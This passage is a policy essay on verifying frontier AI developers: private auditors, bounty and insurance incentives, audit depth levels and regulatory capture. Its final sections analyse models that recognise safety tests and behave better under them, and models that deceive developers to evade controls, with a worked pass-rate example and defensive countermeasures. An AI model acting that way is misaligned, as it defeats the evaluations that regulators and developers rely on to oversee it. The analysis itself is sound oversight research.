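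Supporters believe private regulators would learn faster than a government agency. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, argues that this approach can keep pace with AI and make up for governments' lack of technical expertise. It cites financial auditing as a model that works. That example supports only part of the case, because Congress decided after Enron's collapse that private auditors also needed a public inspector.

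The way the government pays private regulators can also weaken oversight. In *Both Eyes Open* (2023), Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han use evolutionary game theory to study a market in which developers and regulators gradually copy whatever has been most profitable. They find that a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour can discourage good regulation. Developers learn how closely each regulator inspects and behave safely only under the careful ones, who then catch nothing and earn no bounties.

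For example, suppose careful inspection costs a regulator 10 units more than lax inspection. Developers behave safely under a careful regulator and cut corners under a lax one, which catches them 30% of the time. The government later discovers half of the violations that the lax regulator missed.

| What the government pays | Careful regulator's average profit | Lax regulator's average profit |
|---|---|---|
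| 100 for catching a violation | −10 | 30 |
| 100 unless it finds that the regulator missed a violation | 90 | 65 |

Bova and colleagues recommend the second rule. In this example, it works if the government discovers more than about 14% of the violations that regulators miss. The government would need to check the regulators' work, such as by repeating some of their tests. Disasters would be too rare to provide enough feedback, because a lax regulator might collect its fee for years before one happened.

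### Should insurers hire the testers?

In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that the leading proposals for private verification repeat the mistake that discredited credit-rating agencies in 2008. If developers choose and pay their verifiers, lenient verifiers win business. The usual answer is that the government can remove lenient verifiers, but Weil replies that this would require the expertise governments are said to lack. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank where Weil is a fellow, republished the opening of the essay.

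Weil criticizes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026 that would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Weil also criticizes California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from some lawsuits but failed this year. Weil objects that such protection would encourage developers to do only what the certificate required, even when other precautions would reduce more risk for the same money.

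Weil's alternative would require developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer's safety, or hire a specialist to do it, and would lose money if it underestimated the risk. It could also monitor the developer throughout the policy and require improvements as a condition of cover. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, which requires much less knowledge of AI than assessing a developer's safety.

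Weil gives two examples of safety testing that insurers paid for. Fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894, because they lost money when faulty electrical equipment burned buildings down. American car insurers still fund an institute that rates cars for safety, including how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil thinks this still works because buyers are usually the people a product might hurt, so they want serious tests. Customers' demands are a weaker safeguard for AI, because much of the harm could fall on people who never chose to use the model.

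Insurance would charge developers for the risk of ordinary accidents. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $5 billion of harm. A fair premium would be $50 million a year. If better security halved the risk, the premium would fall by $25 million, so the developer would gain from any security work that cost less than that each year.

The same policy would do little about catastrophes. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of $1 trillion of harm costs society $100 million a year on average. But if the policy pays out at most $5 billion, the risk adds only $500,000 to the premium. Weil accepts this limit and proposes other measures for extreme risks, including public oversight and a rule that all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes. Weil also expects tighter security and closer monitoring to reduce both catastrophic and smaller risks.

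Even with insurance, some incentive to be lenient would remain, because developers would choose their insurer and the one that most underestimated the risk could offer the lowest premium. That insurer would soon lose money and correct its estimate if accidents were common, but it might win customers for a decade before an accident that happens once in 20 years. Weil says that insurers also need enough capital to pay large claims, and that developers should bear part of each loss.

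The EU's new arrangement for biometric systems suggests another answer to Weil's objection. Verifiers could compete to develop better tests while a public body decided which developer each one examined. Developers could then no longer reward bad work, though the public body would still need a way to recognise it.

### How much an auditor gets to see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI assurance levels to distinguish audits by the evidence behind their conclusions. Two auditors may reach the same conclusion after one has spent two weeks sending questions to a model and the other has spent a year reading internal records and interviewing staff.

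Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems and roughly matches the best current practice. At higher levels, the auditor sees more confidential information, examines more of the company and relies less on the company's own statements. Level 4 requires continuous checks strong enough to withstand deliberate deception by the company, and could support an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a starting point for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

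The levels measure confidence in the audit, so a developer could receive a bad report at Level 4. A law that used them would have to set a pass mark separately. Illinois does not specify a level. It gives auditors access to whatever is "reasonably necessary", which could allow a deep audit or a fairly shallow one, depending on how much access the auditor insists on.

The higher levels also address the common objection that approving a model before release relies on a test at a single point in time. Developers keep changing their models and safeguards after launch, and Facchini found that audit results can go out of date within a year. A model can also cause harm inside the company before anyone approves it for sale. Illinois addresses part of this risk by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

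### Government approval and the charge of capture

A government could go further than these laws and control how developers build their models as well as how they sell them. For example, it could require outside testing, block training it considered too risky, or make a developer wait before using a new model for AI research.

These measures would affect revenue differently from a rule about sales. A developer could in principle sell a new model while waiting to use it for research, but the wait could delay the developer's next model. The power to block training could prevent a product from being made at all. Either the delay or the block could cost a leading developer far more than a $1 million fine.

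A common objection to strict rules is regulatory capture, in which an industry's largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves. They may support rules that they can afford to follow and their smaller rivals cannot. If outside testing cost $30 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a developer that earns $30 billion, but 6% from one that earns $500 million.

Limits on training, however, would mostly restrict the companies with the most advanced models. Lawmakers could exempt small developers, as Illinois does, although company accounting rules show that a size threshold can encourage firms to stay below it. The charge of regulatory capture would be more convincing if the rules covered small developers with weaker models, or if the largest companies chose the evaluators.

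### Models that recognise tests

All these schemes become less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Some models already produce text during safety tests saying that they may be in a test.

Test results can mislead if a model can tell tests from ordinary use and behaves differently in each. A model's remark that it suspects a test doesn't show that the suspicion improved its behaviour, or how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it suspected a test just as often when working for real customers, the test results could still be a fair guide to its behaviour.

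Suppose a model never misbehaves when it detects a test, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it detects 96% of tests and never mistakes a real task for a test, it will misbehave in 5% of real tasks but only 0.2% of tests. A regulator that runs 300 tests and allows up to three failures would pass this model more than 99% of the time. If the model couldn't detect tests, it would almost never pass.

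A stricter pass mark doesn't solve this. Even if the regulator allowed no failures, the model would pass about 55% of the time, and so would a much safer model that misbehaved in 0.2% of cases everywhere. No pass mark on these tests could separate the two models, because their test results would follow the same pattern. In the terms used earlier, p would equal q, so the developer would earn nothing extra by making the safer model.

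An AI model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test. A developer could therefore apply honestly with a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and threatening to punish cheating would not prevent this.

The regulator needs evidence that doesn't come from an obvious test. It could hide its tests among ordinary requests or examine records of the model's real use. The Illinois law covers some evidence from real use. Developers must report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around their controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but they can report only the deception they notice.

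An auditor could also look inside the model for signs that it treats tests differently from ordinary use. In the EU, certifiers assessing biometric systems can ask for access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after they have exhausted all other reasonable ways of checking it. A certifier that suspected that a model was recognizing tests would have a good argument for access, since more tests of the same kind would not show whether it was.
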